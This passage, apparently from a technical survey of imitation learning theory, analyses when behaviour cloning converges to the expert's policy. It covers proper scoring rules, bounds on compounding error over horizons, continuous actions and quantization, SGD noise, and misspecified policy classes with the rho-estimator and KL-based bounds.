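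More generally, when the log odds of actions are linear in d parameters, Foster and colleagues obtain a bound proportional to d log(n)/n, ignoring other logarithmic factors. A lookup table with |S| states and |A| actions has a similar bound with |S||A| in place of d. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) rounds continuous actions to a finite set and applies the same maximum likelihood guarantee to the rounded actions.

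These bounds are informative when a model has far fewer parameters than there are episodes. For a network with millions of weights, they usually exceed 2 and therefore rule nothing out.

### Log loss in the two-state example

Write σ(x) for e^x/(1 + e^x). In the two-state example, the slope of the population log loss at θ is

L′(θ) = (1 − q)(σ(θ) − σ(1)) + qk(σ(kθ) − σ(k)), with k = 1/2.

Both brackets are negative when θ is below 1, zero at θ = 1 and positive above it. For any q, the loss therefore falls until θ reaches 1 and then rises. At θ = 0 with q = 1/2, the slope is −0.146, so a gradient step raises θ towards the expert. Swamy and colleagues likewise note that the gradient of the cloning term in their example points towards the expert from θ = 0 and vanishes at θ = 1.

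The share of time the expert spends in s2 affects only the precision of the estimate of θ. With 10,000 recorded pairs, the standard error is about 0.023 if every visit is to s1, 0.028 if visits split evenly, and 0.041 if every visit is to s2. The error is larger in s2 because the action probabilities there respond less to θ.

In general, reweighting the states cannot change which policy minimizes the expected log loss as long as every visited state keeps some weight, because the excess log loss is a weighted average of divergences that are all zero at the expert's policy. This requires realizability, because without it a policy has to accept larger errors in some states to reduce errors in others.

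### Losses that recover only part of the policy

Losses other than log loss can also have their minimum at the expert's policy. Statisticians who evaluate weather forecasts call a penalty a proper scoring rule if a forecaster minimises the expected penalty by reporting the true probabilities, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. A policy is a forecast of the expert's next action, so the same test applies. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews a theorem that extends this to predictions that depend on an input, here the state: a rule is strictly proper if and only if the true conditional probabilities are always the only minimiser of the expected penalty, apart from inputs that have probability zero.

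An expert brakes at 60% of amber lights, and a learner brakes with probability p. The Brier loss is the squared difference between p and the outcome, which is 1 if the expert brakes and 0 otherwise. The 0–1 loss is 1 if the learner's more likely action differs from the expert's and 0 otherwise, with ties broken by a coin toss. The linear loss is 1 minus the probability that the learner gave to the expert's action. The table shows the expected losses.

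| Loss | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | Minimised by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.984 | infinite | 0.6 |
| Brier | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| 0–1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | any p above 0.5 |
| Linear | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 1 |

Log and Brier loss both recover 0.6. The excess Brier loss is (p − 0.6)², and the excess log loss is the KL divergence. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) lists the 0–1 score as proper but not strictly proper because, as the table shows, the true value minimises the loss but so does every other p above one half. Even with unlimited data, a learner trained on 0–1 loss learns only that braking is the more common action. That is enough if the expert always takes the same action in a given state.

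The linear loss is not proper, because a learner that always brakes scores better than one that matches the expert. This loss equals the average number of mistakes made by a learner that samples its actions from its policy, so training a learner to minimize mistakes pushes it towards a deterministic policy.

With three or more actions, log loss is essentially the only smooth strictly proper loss that depends just on the probability of the action the expert took. Waghmare and Ziegel prove the corresponding result for continuous outcomes. The Brier loss is also smooth and strictly proper, but it uses the probabilities of the actions the expert did not take as well.

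Developers of language models nevertheless use improper losses on purpose. In *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025), Li, Qiu and colleagues fine-tune models on worked solutions with the loss (1 − p^α)/α, where p is the probability the model assigns to the next piece of text in the solution. This loss approaches log loss as α shrinks to zero and equals the linear loss at α = 1. A learner trained on the driver above would brake at 69% of lights with α = 1/2 and at all of them with α = 1.

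The linear loss gave much better results in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 36.5% on five benchmarks after training with it, against 22.7% with log loss. The two losses performed about equally on medical questions, and log loss did better on a kind of text puzzle that was new to the models. Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to the model's ability in each domain before fine-tuning. At that stage, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the text of the mathematics solutions an average probability of 0.81, whereas the figure for the puzzles was around 0.01. A model that is already strong in a domain can ignore the recorded steps to which it assigns low probability, many of which may be noise, but a weak model has to learn from them.

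None of this contradicts the consistency result, because the benchmarks measure whether answers are correct. A model that always takes the most common step may well answer more questions correctly than one that reproduces the variety in its demonstrations, including the mistakes. The linear loss is still the wrong choice for recovering the expert's actual distribution.

### Squared error and averaged actions

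Squared error recovers only the mean of the expert's actions. For example, if an expert driver approaching an obstacle steers left (−1) half the time and right (+1) the other half, the learner converges to 0 and drives straight ahead, which the expert never does.

Minimising squared error recovers the expert's policy if the expert is deterministic, since the mean action is then the action itself. It also does so if the expert's steering angles follow a bell curve of known width, because minimising squared error is then the same as minimising log loss over bell curves of that width. In these terms, squared error fails for the driver who steers −1 or +1 because realizability fails, since no bell curve has two peaks.

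Fitting the bell curve's variance as well as its mean still does not recover the driver's policy. The best fit has the correct mean (0) and variance (1), but its density is 0.40 at 0 and 0.24 at −1 and at +1, the two angles the driver uses. A policy class that can put separate probabilities on −1 and +1, trained with log loss, would recover the driver's even split.

### Training on the expert's costs

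The cost-based loss that Milios and colleagues use for controllers avoids averaging the expert's actions. It adds an action's immediate cost to an estimate of the future cost from the next state. The estimate comes from a separate network, V, which they first fit to the controller's optimal future cost at sampled states.

In the example with next state x² − u², V is x² and the loss is x² + (x² − u²)². At x = 0.5, the loss is 0.25 for both u = 0.5 and u = −0.5, but 0.3125 for their average, u = 0. The loss therefore has two equal minima with a local maximum between them at u = 0, which is where squared error has its only minimum.

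Training the policy this way requires only states, the known cost function and a model of how the system moves, not recorded actions. The policy converges to actions that are optimal for the fitted V, so any error in V remains however many states the policy trains on. The proof also requires at least one optimal policy to vary continuously with the state. In the paper's obstacle task, the best side to pass on presumably switches at the centre line, in which case the theorem does not cover that task.

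The method still worked well there. Over 500 simulated runs, the cloned policy had an average cost of 3.6, while the network trained on costs averaged 0.31. Minimising the same loss afresh at every step, without a policy network, lowered the average cost to 0.24 but took about 650 times as long per action.

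## From matching single actions to matching whole episodes

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to match the expert's individual actions, but a user of the policy cares about whole episodes, in which one wrong action can change every state that follows. For a fixed horizon, if the per-step error tends to zero, so does the error over the whole episode. The number of demonstrations this requires depends on the horizon, whether the expert is stochastic, and whether actions are discrete or continuous. We assume throughout that the policy class contains the expert's policy, because misspecification has its own effects that depend on the horizon.

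### The quadratic bound

Suppose each step of an episode incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and a policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states a deterministic expert visits. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that over H steps this policy's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most H²ε. One factor of H is the number of chances to make a mistake. The other comes from compounding error, in which a mistake can lead the learner into states for which it has no examples, where it may keep making mistakes until the episode ends.

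Suppose a learner steers wrongly with probability ε = 0.001 at each step on the road, and a wrong turn puts the car in a ditch for the rest of the episode. Each step in the ditch, including the step on which the car enters it, has a cost of 1. The last column shows a road with no ditch, where a mistake adds a cost of 1 only on the step when it happens.

| Horizon | Expected cost with a ditch | H²ε | Expected cost without a ditch |
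| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1,000 | 1 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the cost with a ditch by 89. Growth slows after that, because the cost cannot exceed H.

Ross and colleagues give a bound that interpolates between the two cases. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The learner's extra cost is then at most uHε. If the expert can quickly get back on course, u is a small constant; in the ditch example, it can be as large as H. Here, however, ε must be the error rate in the states the learner reaches. Recordings of the expert don't provide that rate, so DAgger has the expert label states from the learner's own runs.

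Ross and colleagues describe the quadratic bound as tight, meaning that some policy with error rate ε incurs an extra cost of that order. But cloning would not necessarily produce such a policy. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in Ross and Bagnell's example, cloning copies the expert perfectly after a single demonstration. A statement about learning therefore has to start from the number of demonstrations rather than ε.

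### Counting episodes instead of mistakes

The error rate ε also doesn't show how mistakes are spread across episodes. Suppose one episode in 1,000 is rainy throughout and the rest are dry, and a learner gets every step wrong in the rain and none in dry weather. Its error rate is again 0.001, so H²ε is still 10 for 100-step episodes. But its expected extra cost is at most 0.1, because it makes no mistakes in 999 of every 1,000 episodes.

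What separates this learner from the one near the ditch is p, the probability of departing from the expert's actions at least once in an episode. Over 100 steps, p is 0.001 for the learner that fails in rain and 0.095 for the one that can fall into the ditch. Foster and colleagues obtain a better bound by controlling the distribution of whole episodes, which determines p. If the expert is deterministic and the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R, then

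J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ 4R · D_H²(P_π̂, P_E),

where J is expected total reward, and P_π̂ and P_E are the distributions over episodes. The proof takes three steps.

1. Run the expert, and in every state it visits also draw an action from the learner. The probability that at least one of these actions differs from the expert's is p. Up to the first difference, the learner would have had the same episode, so p is also the probability that the learner departs from the expert's policy when it runs alone. This step moves the question from the learner's states to the expert's, which are the ones in the recordings.
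2. Pair up the two sets of episodes so that they coincide whenever the learner makes no departure. The rewards can then differ only in the remaining fraction p of episodes, and by at most R, so the reward gap is at most Rp.
3. The expert never departs from its own policy, so P_E is zero for every episode that contains a departure. Such an episode τ contributes (0 − √P_π̂(τ))² = P_π̂(τ) to the squared Hellinger distance. Together these episodes contribute p, so p ≤ D_H².

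Argued this way, the gap is at most R·D_H², so the constant 4 is larger than it needs to be.

The maximum likelihood bound from the previous section shrinks like 1/n. In that section's example, with 1,000 candidate policies and 10,000 episodes, it limits D_H² to about 0.002, so the theorem limits the reward gap to 0.008R. If the environment gives a single reward of at most 1 at the end of the episode, R is 1 and the bound on the reward gap doesn't depend on the horizon. With a reward of up to 1 per step, R equals H, and the bound grows linearly with the horizon instead of quadratically.

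No learner can improve on a gap of order R/n in general. Suppose one starting state occurs in a fraction 1/n of episodes, and in that state the expert goes either left or right, and the wrong choice loses the entire reward R. All n recordings miss the state with probability about 0.37. The learner then has to guess, so its overall expected loss is about 0.18R/n. Access to the expert doesn't help, because the environment draws the starting state and the learner can't query the expert about a state it has never encountered. Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound of this order that also covers online learners.

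### Experts who act at random

The third step fails for a stochastic expert, because an unusual action no longer shows that the learner has departed from the expert's policy. If an expert driver brakes at 70% of amber lights and the learner brakes at 65%, the squared Hellinger distance D_H² between them is only 0.0029. But if braking earns a reward of R, the learner loses 0.05R, about 18 times R·D_H².

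In general, the gap is at most R times the Hellinger distance, without the square. In the numerical example above, this gives 0.045R. Halving this bound takes four times as many episodes, whereas halving the bound for a deterministic expert takes twice as many.

The slower 1/√n rate is a property of the problem. After 100 lights, a learner's estimate of the driver's braking rate is typically off by about 0.05. The learner then loses about 0.05R under a reward for braking if the estimate is too low, or under a reward for not braking if it is too high. Online learners face the same limit because querying the driver at another light only adds one more sample.

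The expert in this example is not optimal, since a driver who always braked (or never did) would get more reward. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* notes that the 1/√n lower bound depends on allowing suboptimal experts. Foster and colleagues refine their upper bound so that the slow term is proportional to how much the expert's random choices affect its expected reward. That term is zero for a commuter who alternates between two equally fast routes.

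Rajaraman and colleagues' log(N)/N bound for lookup tables also covers stochastic experts. It is compatible with the 1/√n rate because it averages the reward gap over all the recordings the learner might have received. The counted share of braking averages exactly 0.7, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. The 1/√n lower bound instead applies, with some fixed probability, to the gap from the one set of recordings the learner has. A developer who trains a single policy should therefore expect the slower rate.

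### Lookup tables and known transitions

For deterministic experts and lookup tables, Rajaraman and colleagues show that cloning loses at most about |S|H²/N in expected reward, and that no algorithm has a better worst case, even one that queries the expert while acting. The bound is again quadratic in the horizon because policies in this setting may use a different rule at every step, so the learner must learn H tables instead of one. At each step, the chance of reaching a state that the recordings don't cover for that step can be about |S|/N. Over an episode this adds up to H|S|/N, and the learner can lose up to H in reward after reaching such a state, which gives the |S|H²/N bound.

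This agrees with Foster and colleagues' result up to logarithmic factors, because using a separate rule for each step makes log |Π| grow linearly with H. The better dependence on the horizon therefore comes from using the same rule at every step, as neural network policies usually do. It also follows that DAgger cannot beat cloning in the worst case, although it can do much better when the expert can recover from mistakes.

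Knowing the transition probabilities helps. Rajaraman and colleagues' MIMIC-MD algorithm copies a deterministic expert in every recorded state. In the remaining states, it picks actions that bring its predicted state distribution close to the recorded one. Its loss is at most about the smaller of H√(|S|/N) and |S|H^(3/2)/N. With 1,000 states, 100 steps and 100,000 demonstrations, both expressions equal 10, ignoring constants. The corresponding figure for cloning is 100, the maximum possible loss. MIMIC-MD needs no new interaction with the environment, but it does need the transition probabilities, which a hospital with only patient records, for example, does not have.

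Foster and colleagues also tested how the horizon affects cloning in practice by training policies with log loss at several episode lengths in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. For a given number of demonstrations, the normalised reward gap did not grow with the horizon in either environment, which is what their theorem predicts when R stays fixed. Errors could still compound in other environments, and for continuous actions like those of Walker2d, there are constructions in which they compound severely.

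### Continuous actions

A learner that steers at 10.001 degrees when the expert steers at 10 is nearly right, but the squared Hellinger distance between the two deterministic policies is 2, the maximum. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that this is typical. From n noiseless samples of a function whose slope is at most 1, a learner can predict the function's values to within an error of order 1/n, yet its probability of predicting the exact value at a new input can be zero for every n. In such cases, Ross and Bagnell's bound and Foster and colleagues' theorem give no useful guarantee for a deterministic expert, so convergence has to mean that the distance between actions tends to zero.

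Small distances can compound much faster than quadratically. Simchowitz and colleagues study environments that are stable in a strong sense: if two copies start in different states and receive the same actions, the difference between them shrinks exponentially. The environment is also stable when the expert controls it. Even so, they construct families of such problems in which a learner can reach an action error of order ε_n in the expert's states, while its extra cost when it acts is at least of order

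min(1.05^H ε_n, c).

Here c depends only on how smooth the learned policy is. The result covers every offline method that returns a "simple" policy, including those given the cost function. A simple policy is a smooth function of the current state, possibly with added noise that has the same distribution in every state.

The construction centers on two environments that look the same in the recordings. Let x be a deviation in a direction in which the expert never deviates. In one version, the next deviation is 1.5x plus the learner's action in the first environment, and −0.875x plus the action in the second. The first expert would respond with −1.5x and the second with 0.875x, and either response cancels the deviation in one step. A learner that responds with ax multiplies the deviation by 1.5 + a in the first environment and by −0.875 + a in the second. The best compromise, a = −0.3125,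 makes the size of the deviation grow by a factor of about 1.19 per step in both, so an initial deviation of 0.0001 reaches 0.54 after 50 steps.

Without control, both environments would return to rest. In the first environment, motion in a second direction damps deviations in the first direction, but the expert's actions in the second direction cancel this damping. The recordings contain those actions, so a learner that imitates them well becomes vulnerable to deviations in the first direction. These deviations come from another region of the state space, where the learner has to estimate a nonlinear function and gets it slightly wrong.

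Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on this construction. As training went on, the cloning loss on held-out data fell, but the policies performed worse when run. Purely random actions ended up doing better than every learned policy because the environment kept damping their effects.

More elaborate policies did better than plain cloning. One was a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise and can represent complicated distributions. Another method, action chunking, executes several actions at a time without observing the state in between, so the environment's stability can damp errors within each chunk. In the experiments, action chunking avoided exponential error growth.

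Other conditions remove the problem. If the learner knows the transitions, it can restrict itself to policies that keep the environment stable. If the expert's states are spread out enough to show how the expert responds to deviations in every direction, plain cloning suffices, and its extra cost grows only polynomially with the horizon. But if the environment itself is unstable and the state has enough dimensions, there are problems in which any offline learner's cost grows like 2^H ε_n, up to a constant, whatever kind of policy it uses.

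### Why a fixed horizon matters

None of these lower bounds contradicts consistency. At any fixed H, 1.05^H is a constant, so the bound tends to zero with ε_n. Uniform convergence in the horizon is a stronger property, because it requires a single number of demonstrations to make the error small at every horizon. Pointwise convergence does not guarantee this, since the number of demonstrations needed may grow without limit as H increases.

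The road with the ditch shows the problem with discrete actions. If a learner errs independently with probability 1/n at each step, its probability of staying on the road for any fixed number of steps tends to one. Over n steps, however, it ends up in the ditch with probability about 0.63, no matter how large n is. To drive safely as the episode length H grows, the learner would need an error rate that falls faster than 1/H.

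With continuous actions, the horizon can grow only logarithmically with the number of demonstrations. Suppose ε_n = 1/n, one of the rates Simchowitz and colleagues cover. Then 1.05^H ε_n reaches 1 at a horizon of about 283 with a million demonstrations and about 566 with a trillion, so a millionfold increase in data only doubles the horizon.

Some learners have uniform guarantees. Foster and colleagues' bound does not depend on the horizon H when the policy class is finite and its size does not grow with H, the expert is deterministic, and the total reward has a fixed range. The bound also assumes that the demonstrations are as long as the episodes in which the policy will run, so it does not cover a policy trained on ten-minute drives and deployed for ten hours.

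### Rounding actions to a finite set

One way to apply the discrete theory to continuous actions is to round them to a finite set of values, which is called quantization. Developers of robot policies based on language-model architectures often do this because those architectures predict discrete symbols. However, if the set of values is fixed, the learner converges to a rounded version of the expert's policy rather than to the policy itself.

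*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* analyses what this costs over an episode. For a stochastic expert in a stable environment, with policies whose action distributions change gradually from state to state, the reward gap is at most of order

H√(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + H²ε_q,

where ε_q is the average rounding error. More demonstrations shrink only the first term. With 100 steps and ε_q = 0.001, the second term is 10, out of a possible total reward of 100. To remove it in the limit, one would have to use finer rounding as the dataset grows, which in turn makes the policy class larger.

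The rounding method also matters. Dividing the range of actions into equal bins limits the error for every possible action, while a learned quantizer, fitted to the expert's actions, may limit it only on average over those actions. The paper constructs a stable environment in which a learned quantizer has an average error of order ε_q on the expert's data, yet the rounded expert loses reward in proportion to H, even with unlimited demonstrations. Small rounding errors push the policy into states where the quantizer's error is large but which contribute little to the average over the expert's data.

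The paper also proposes a way to reduce the rounding term to Hε_q. The learner fits a model of the transitions, runs its policy inside that model from the true starting state, and then carries out the resulting actions in the real environment. Rounding errors can't affect these actions because they are already chosen, but the learner also can't respond to what happens during the real episode, so the method depends on a stable environment and an accurate model. For deterministic experts, the paper proves a lower bound of order H(1/n + ε_q) that applies to offline methods that learn each step's rule without data from later steps, so the Hε_q rate is the best possible in general.

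### Flat loss, swinging reward

A trained network may perform badly even when the right policy minimizes the loss and data are plentiful. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) cloned a deterministic expert in Walker2d from 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, using networks that could represent the expert's policy. The cloning loss on held-out data fell smoothly during training, but the reward swung widely, sometimes from one weight update to the next. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would therefore not reliably select a good policy.

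The swings continued even when the learner received fresh demonstrations at every update, so a shortage of data did not cause them. Block and colleagues trace the swings to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which estimates each update from a small random batch of examples. The resulting noise in the weights hardly changes the predicted actions, but over a thousand steps the environment can amplify a tiny change into a fall.

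A simplified model in the paper has a single parameter θ with target value μ. The cloning loss is (θ − μ)²/2, and the reward drops abruptly if θ is more than a small distance from μ, as when a walking robot loses its balance. With a constant step size, SGD keeps fluctuating around μ and can spend much of its time where the reward is low. Consistency theorems describe the exact minimiser of the empirical loss, which converges to μ and so avoids this problem.

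Changing the network's architecture or adding standard regularisation did not stop the swings. Larger batches and a rapidly shrinking step size helped but required a lot of computation. Keeping a running average of the weights that favoured recent values, and deploying the averaged network, worked best. It reduced the swings in every setting Block and colleagues tried and never lowered performance. They found a similar sensitivity in language models with 270 million parameters trained on short children's stories. When networks a few updates apart continued the same opening, their stories soon diverged.

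## When the policy class does not contain the expert

Realizability rarely holds exactly. A human driver may react to a siren that the car's cameras do not record, and a small language model cannot reproduce everything a larger one does. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, add the case of an expert who uses the whole history of an episode while the learner sees only the current state. In all these cases, a learner that must return a policy from its class cannot be consistent, however many demonstrations it has. It usually still converges to something, and the loss determines what. (Methods that also model the states can be misspecified in a further way, which a later section covers.)

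### The closest policy in KL divergence

The identity behind the realizable guarantee does not require the class to contain the expert. A policy's excess log loss is still the KL divergence from the expert's action probabilities to its own, averaged over the states the expert visits. With unlimited demonstrations, log loss therefore selects the policy in the class that minimises

Σ_s d_E(s) D_KL(π_E(·|s) ‖ π(·|s)).

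Statisticians call this policy the KL projection of the expert onto the class. By the chain rule for KL divergence, it also minimises the divergence between the expert's and the learner's distributions over whole episodes, which is H times this average.

Suppose that in the two-state example the learner has to use the same probability p for action a2 in both states. The expert's probabilities are 0.731 in s1 and 0.622 in s2, so no value of p is right in both. Overall, the expert takes a2 on a fraction

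m = (1 − q) × 0.731 + q × 0.622

of steps, and the population log loss is −m log p − (1 − m) log(1 − p). It is lowest at p = m. The limit is therefore 0.72 if the expert spends a tenth of its time in s2 (q = 0.1), 0.68 if it splits its time evenly, and 0.63 if it spends nine tenths of its time there.

The expert's policy is the same in all three cases, but the learner converges to a different policy in each. Reweighting the visited states changes the limit here, which it could not do under realizability. A learner with recordings from q = 0.1 converges to 0.72, and more recordings of the same kind will not move it towards 0.63, even if it will run where q = 0.9. In most environments the learner's own actions also affect which states it visits, so the expert's weights may be wrong for the learner. Methods that try to restore the learner's own state distribution could therefore change the limit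 under misspecification.

The projection need not be unique. Suppose an expert brakes at 50% of amber lights and the class contains only policies that brake at 40% and 60%. Both have the same population loss. The learner picks whichever is closer to the recorded share of braking, and its choice can keep changing as recordings accumulate, so its policy does not converge even though its loss does.

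### A substitute for consistency

Since the error cannot tend to zero, the natural replacement is to ask that the learner do nearly as well as the best policy in the class. Rohatgi and colleagues express this as a bound on the squared Hellinger distance between episode distributions:

D_H²(P_π̂, P_E) ≤ C · min_π D_H²(P_π, P_E) + ε_n,

where the minimum is over the policy class and ε_n tends to zero as demonstrations accumulate. The constant C is the approximation factor. With C = 1, the learner matches the best policy in the class in the limit. With C = 50, its squared distance may remain 50 times larger than necessary, whatever the amount of data. When the class contains the expert, the minimum is zero and the bound implies consistency for any finite C.

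The bounds in the previous section scale with the reward range R. They imply that the part of the reward gap that more data cannot remove grows with √C in general and with C for a deterministic expert.

Misspecification can still do harm over long episodes when the approximation factor is 1, because the factor measures only how much the learner adds to the error that no policy in the class can avoid. In the two-state example with q = 1/2 and a single probability p = 0.68, the squared distance from the expert is about 0.03 over 10 steps and 0.31 over 100. No other value of p gives a noticeably smaller distance.

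### How much log loss can lose

Log loss minimises KL divergence, while the bound above uses Hellinger distance. In the two-state example with q = 1/2, the per-step Hellinger distance to the expert is smallest at p = 0.678, and the KL divergence is smallest at p = 0.677. These two values of p can be much further apart when the Hellinger distance and KL divergence are measured over a long episode.

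Let W limit how badly any policy in the class can underestimate the expert, so that π_E(a|s)/π(a|s) ≤ W for every state and action. Write π̄ for the policy in the class closest to the expert in Hellinger distance and π_∞ for the one log loss selects with unlimited data. Then

D_H²(P_E, P_π_∞) ≤ D_KL(P_E‖P_π_∞) ≤ D_KL(P_E‖P_π̄) ≤ (2 + H log W) D_H²(P_E, P_π̄).

The first step holds because the squared Hellinger distance never exceeds the KL divergence, and the second because π_∞ minimises the KL divergence over the class. The third uses the standard inequality D_KL(P‖Q) ≤ (2 + log V) D_H²(P,Q), which holds when P is never more than V times Q. Over an episode of H steps, the ratio of P to Q can reach V = W^H, so log V = H log W.

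The approximation factor of log loss is therefore at most about H log W. For finitely many demonstrations, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a bound with a factor of the same order, but the term in it that shrinks with n may also grow with H.

### Why the factor really grows

Rohatgi and colleagues show with a small construction that log loss can actually incur a factor of this size. Here it is in terms of driving, with episodes of 100 steps and the weather as part of the state. It snows in one episode in 1,000 and rains in 23% of them. The expert uses low gear at every step in snow and normal gear at every step otherwise. The class contains two policies:

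- Policy A is perfect except in snow, where it uses low gear with probability only 1/10 at each step.
- Policy B is perfect except in rain, where it picks the wrong gear on the first step with probability 1/5.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Episodes with a wrong action, per 1,000 | 1 | 46 |
| Squared Hellinger distance from the expert | 0.002 | 0.049 |
| Expected log loss per episode | 0.230 | 0.051 |

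Policy A is clearly the better imitation, but minimizing log loss selects policy B. In a snowy episode, policy A incurs a loss of log 10, or 2.3, at each of the 100 steps, for a total of 230. That far outweighs its perfect record in the other 999 episodes. The squared Hellinger distance counts the same snowy episode as at most 2, however many steps go wrong.

Minimizing log loss here selects a policy whose squared distance from the expert is 24 times the smallest available. If episodes had 200 steps, policy A's log loss on a snowy episode would be 461, and minimizing log loss would still select policy B if rain were twice as common, which would raise the ratio to about 49. More data does not help, because policy B has the lower expected log loss even though policy A is closer to the expert.

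If policy A gave low gear zero probability in snow, a single snowy recording would make its log loss infinite. A policy that tossed a coin at every step, whatever the weather, would then have lower log loss and be chosen over A. So without a limit on W, the approximation factor of log loss can be infinite.

### The benign case

Foster and colleagues concentrate on realizable classes, but they also have a bound for misspecified ones that contains no explicit factor of H. In the form that Rohatgi and colleagues use in their proofs, the squared Hellinger distance of the log-loss policy is, up to constants, at most

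log(|Π|/δ)/n + min_π χ²(P_E‖P_π).

The chi-squared divergence is χ²(P‖Q) = Σ_x (P(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x). It is large when a policy gives low probability to something the expert does often. With unlimited data, the bound follows because the KL divergence never exceeds the chi-squared divergence.

Log loss is therefore safe if some policy in the class gives every likely expert episode a reasonable probability. Policy A does not meet this condition, and its divergence is about 10^97, all of it from snow. Policy B has a divergence of 0.058, so the bound correctly implies that minimizing log loss will produce an acceptable policy, although it does not produce the best one.

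The horizon can also affect the bound through the divergence. For the two-state learner with a single p and q = 1/2, the chi-squared divergence is 0.14 over 10 steps and 2.8 over 100. The second value is uninformative as a bound because the squared Hellinger distance is at most 2. The learner's actual squared Hellinger distance over 100 steps is 0.31.

### An estimator that avoids the horizon factor

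The snow example suggests a remedy: limit how much any one episode can count against a policy. The ρ-estimator, which Baraud, Birgé and Sart developed for general statistical problems, does this. Rohatgi and colleagues apply it to imitation. To compare a policy π with a rival π′, we compute for each recorded episode the ratio r of the probabilities that the two policies give to the expert's actions, multiplied over all H steps. The episode then contributes

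τ(r) = (1 − √r)/(1 + √r),

which lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the rival fits better. The estimator adds these contributions and returns the policy whose total against its strongest rival is smallest.

When we compare policy A with policy B, a snowy episode contributes almost 1 against A, instead of 230. A rainy episode contributes 0.056 in favour of A, since r = 1/0.8. The average per episode is 0.001 − 0.23 × 0.056, or about −0.012, so with enough recordings the ρ-estimator correctly selects policy A.

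Rohatgi and colleagues prove that its approximation factor is a constant independent of H and W, and that its error shrinks as fast with n as that of log loss in the realizable case. The constant in their proof is 68, so the guarantee improves on 2 + H log W only when H log W is above 66.

The ρ-estimator is hard to compute. Log loss is a sum over steps, so standard training methods can handle it one small batch at a time. The ρ-estimator instead applies a nonlinear function to a product over the entire episode, and evaluating each candidate policy requires a search for its strongest rival. This is feasible for a short list of policies but not for every possible setting of a neural network's weights.

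In practice, it can be used to choose among a few policies already trained with log loss on separate parts of the data. That makes the guarantee more reliable but leaves the factor at about H log W. If the expert is a model whose action probabilities are available, as in distillation, mixing a little of the expert's policy into each candidate inside the log loss also removes the dependence on W, but the factor is still about H, up to logarithms.

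### Objectives that add up over steps

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that replacing log loss with another per-step loss that does not grow with the horizon cannot work in general. Their theorem covers any method that picks the rule for step h using only the expert's behaviour up to that step and the rules already picked. Minimising a sum of per-step losses is such a method when the class allows a separate choice of rule at each step. The theorem holds even when the method is given the expert's exact policy up to the current step, so more data would not remove the limitation.

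In the proof, the expert has a secret string z of H random bits and plays one bit per step. Each episode also starts with a random H-bit string x, which the expert ignores. At each step, the learner must choose a rule from a list that has one rule for each possible string g. The rule for g plays the next bit of g if the bits so far match g and x differs from g. Otherwise, it plays a third action that the expert never uses.

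A learner that used g = z at every step would fail only when x = z, which happens in one episode in 2^H. But at step h the learner has seen only the first h bits of z, so it has to guess the rest. Half the time, the next bit of its current guess is wrong and it must switch to another string. Each new string adds one value of x on which the policy fails. A learner that switches only when forced uses (H + 1)/2 strings on average, or 5.5 for ten steps, so it fails about that many times as often as the best policy. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can avoid growth in proportion to H.

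The paper acknowledges that the best policy's error in this game is exponentially small, which is a large caveat to the theorem. With 100 steps, even 50 times that error is far too small to matter. The snow example is more worrying in practice because its best policy's error can be of ordinary size, but the example applies to log loss, not to every per-step objective.

Methods that treat the episode as a whole face a computational obstacle. Rohatgi and colleagues consider policies whose log odds are linear in fixed features, for which log loss is easy to minimise. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a constant factor for this class, or even one that grows slightly faster than any power of log H. This does not rule out a factor such as √H. When there are two actions and the features and weights are bounded, they reduce the factor to H/K by learning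 in blocks of K steps. The running time is polynomial for any fixed K but grows quickly with K.

### Measuring the error in KL divergence

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, argue that the factor of H comes from the choice of distance. Log loss minimises KL divergence, so they measure both the learner's error and the best policy's error in KL divergence as well. With unlimited data the approximation factor is then 1 by definition. Their contribution is to show what happens with finite data. If log W is at most G, the learner's KL divergence is, up to constants, at most

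(1 + η) min_π D_KL(P_E‖P_π) + ((1 + η)²/η) · HG log(|Π|/δ)/n

for any η > 0, when the policy uses the same rule at every step. The first term has no factor of H. The horizon appears only in the second, which more demonstrations can shrink.

Xu and colleagues also prove that the linear dependence on H in the second term is unavoidable in general, even if the class contains the expert. They further show that if the factor is exactly 1, the error term cannot shrink like 1/n in general. For any learner that returns a policy from the class, there are problems in which its KL divergence exceeds the best policy's by at least order H/√n with some fixed probability. Learners can still approach the best policy's KL divergence, but more slowly.

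Whether the new bound settles the matter depends on what the user wants. Log loss still selects the same policy, which in the snow example is policy B, because its KL divergence of 0.051 is lower than policy A's 0.230. That ranking is reasonable for a user who needs good probability forecasts of the expert's actions. But a user who wants episodes without mistakes still gets 46 bad episodes per 1,000 with policy B, compared with 1 with policy A. KL divergence does limit the loss of reward to at most R√(D_KL/2), but for policy B this limit is 0.16R, while the true loss is at most 0.046R. When reward is the goal, Xu and colleagues therefore seem to go too far in calling the horizon factor an artefact of the metric.

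### Reverse KL in language-model distillation

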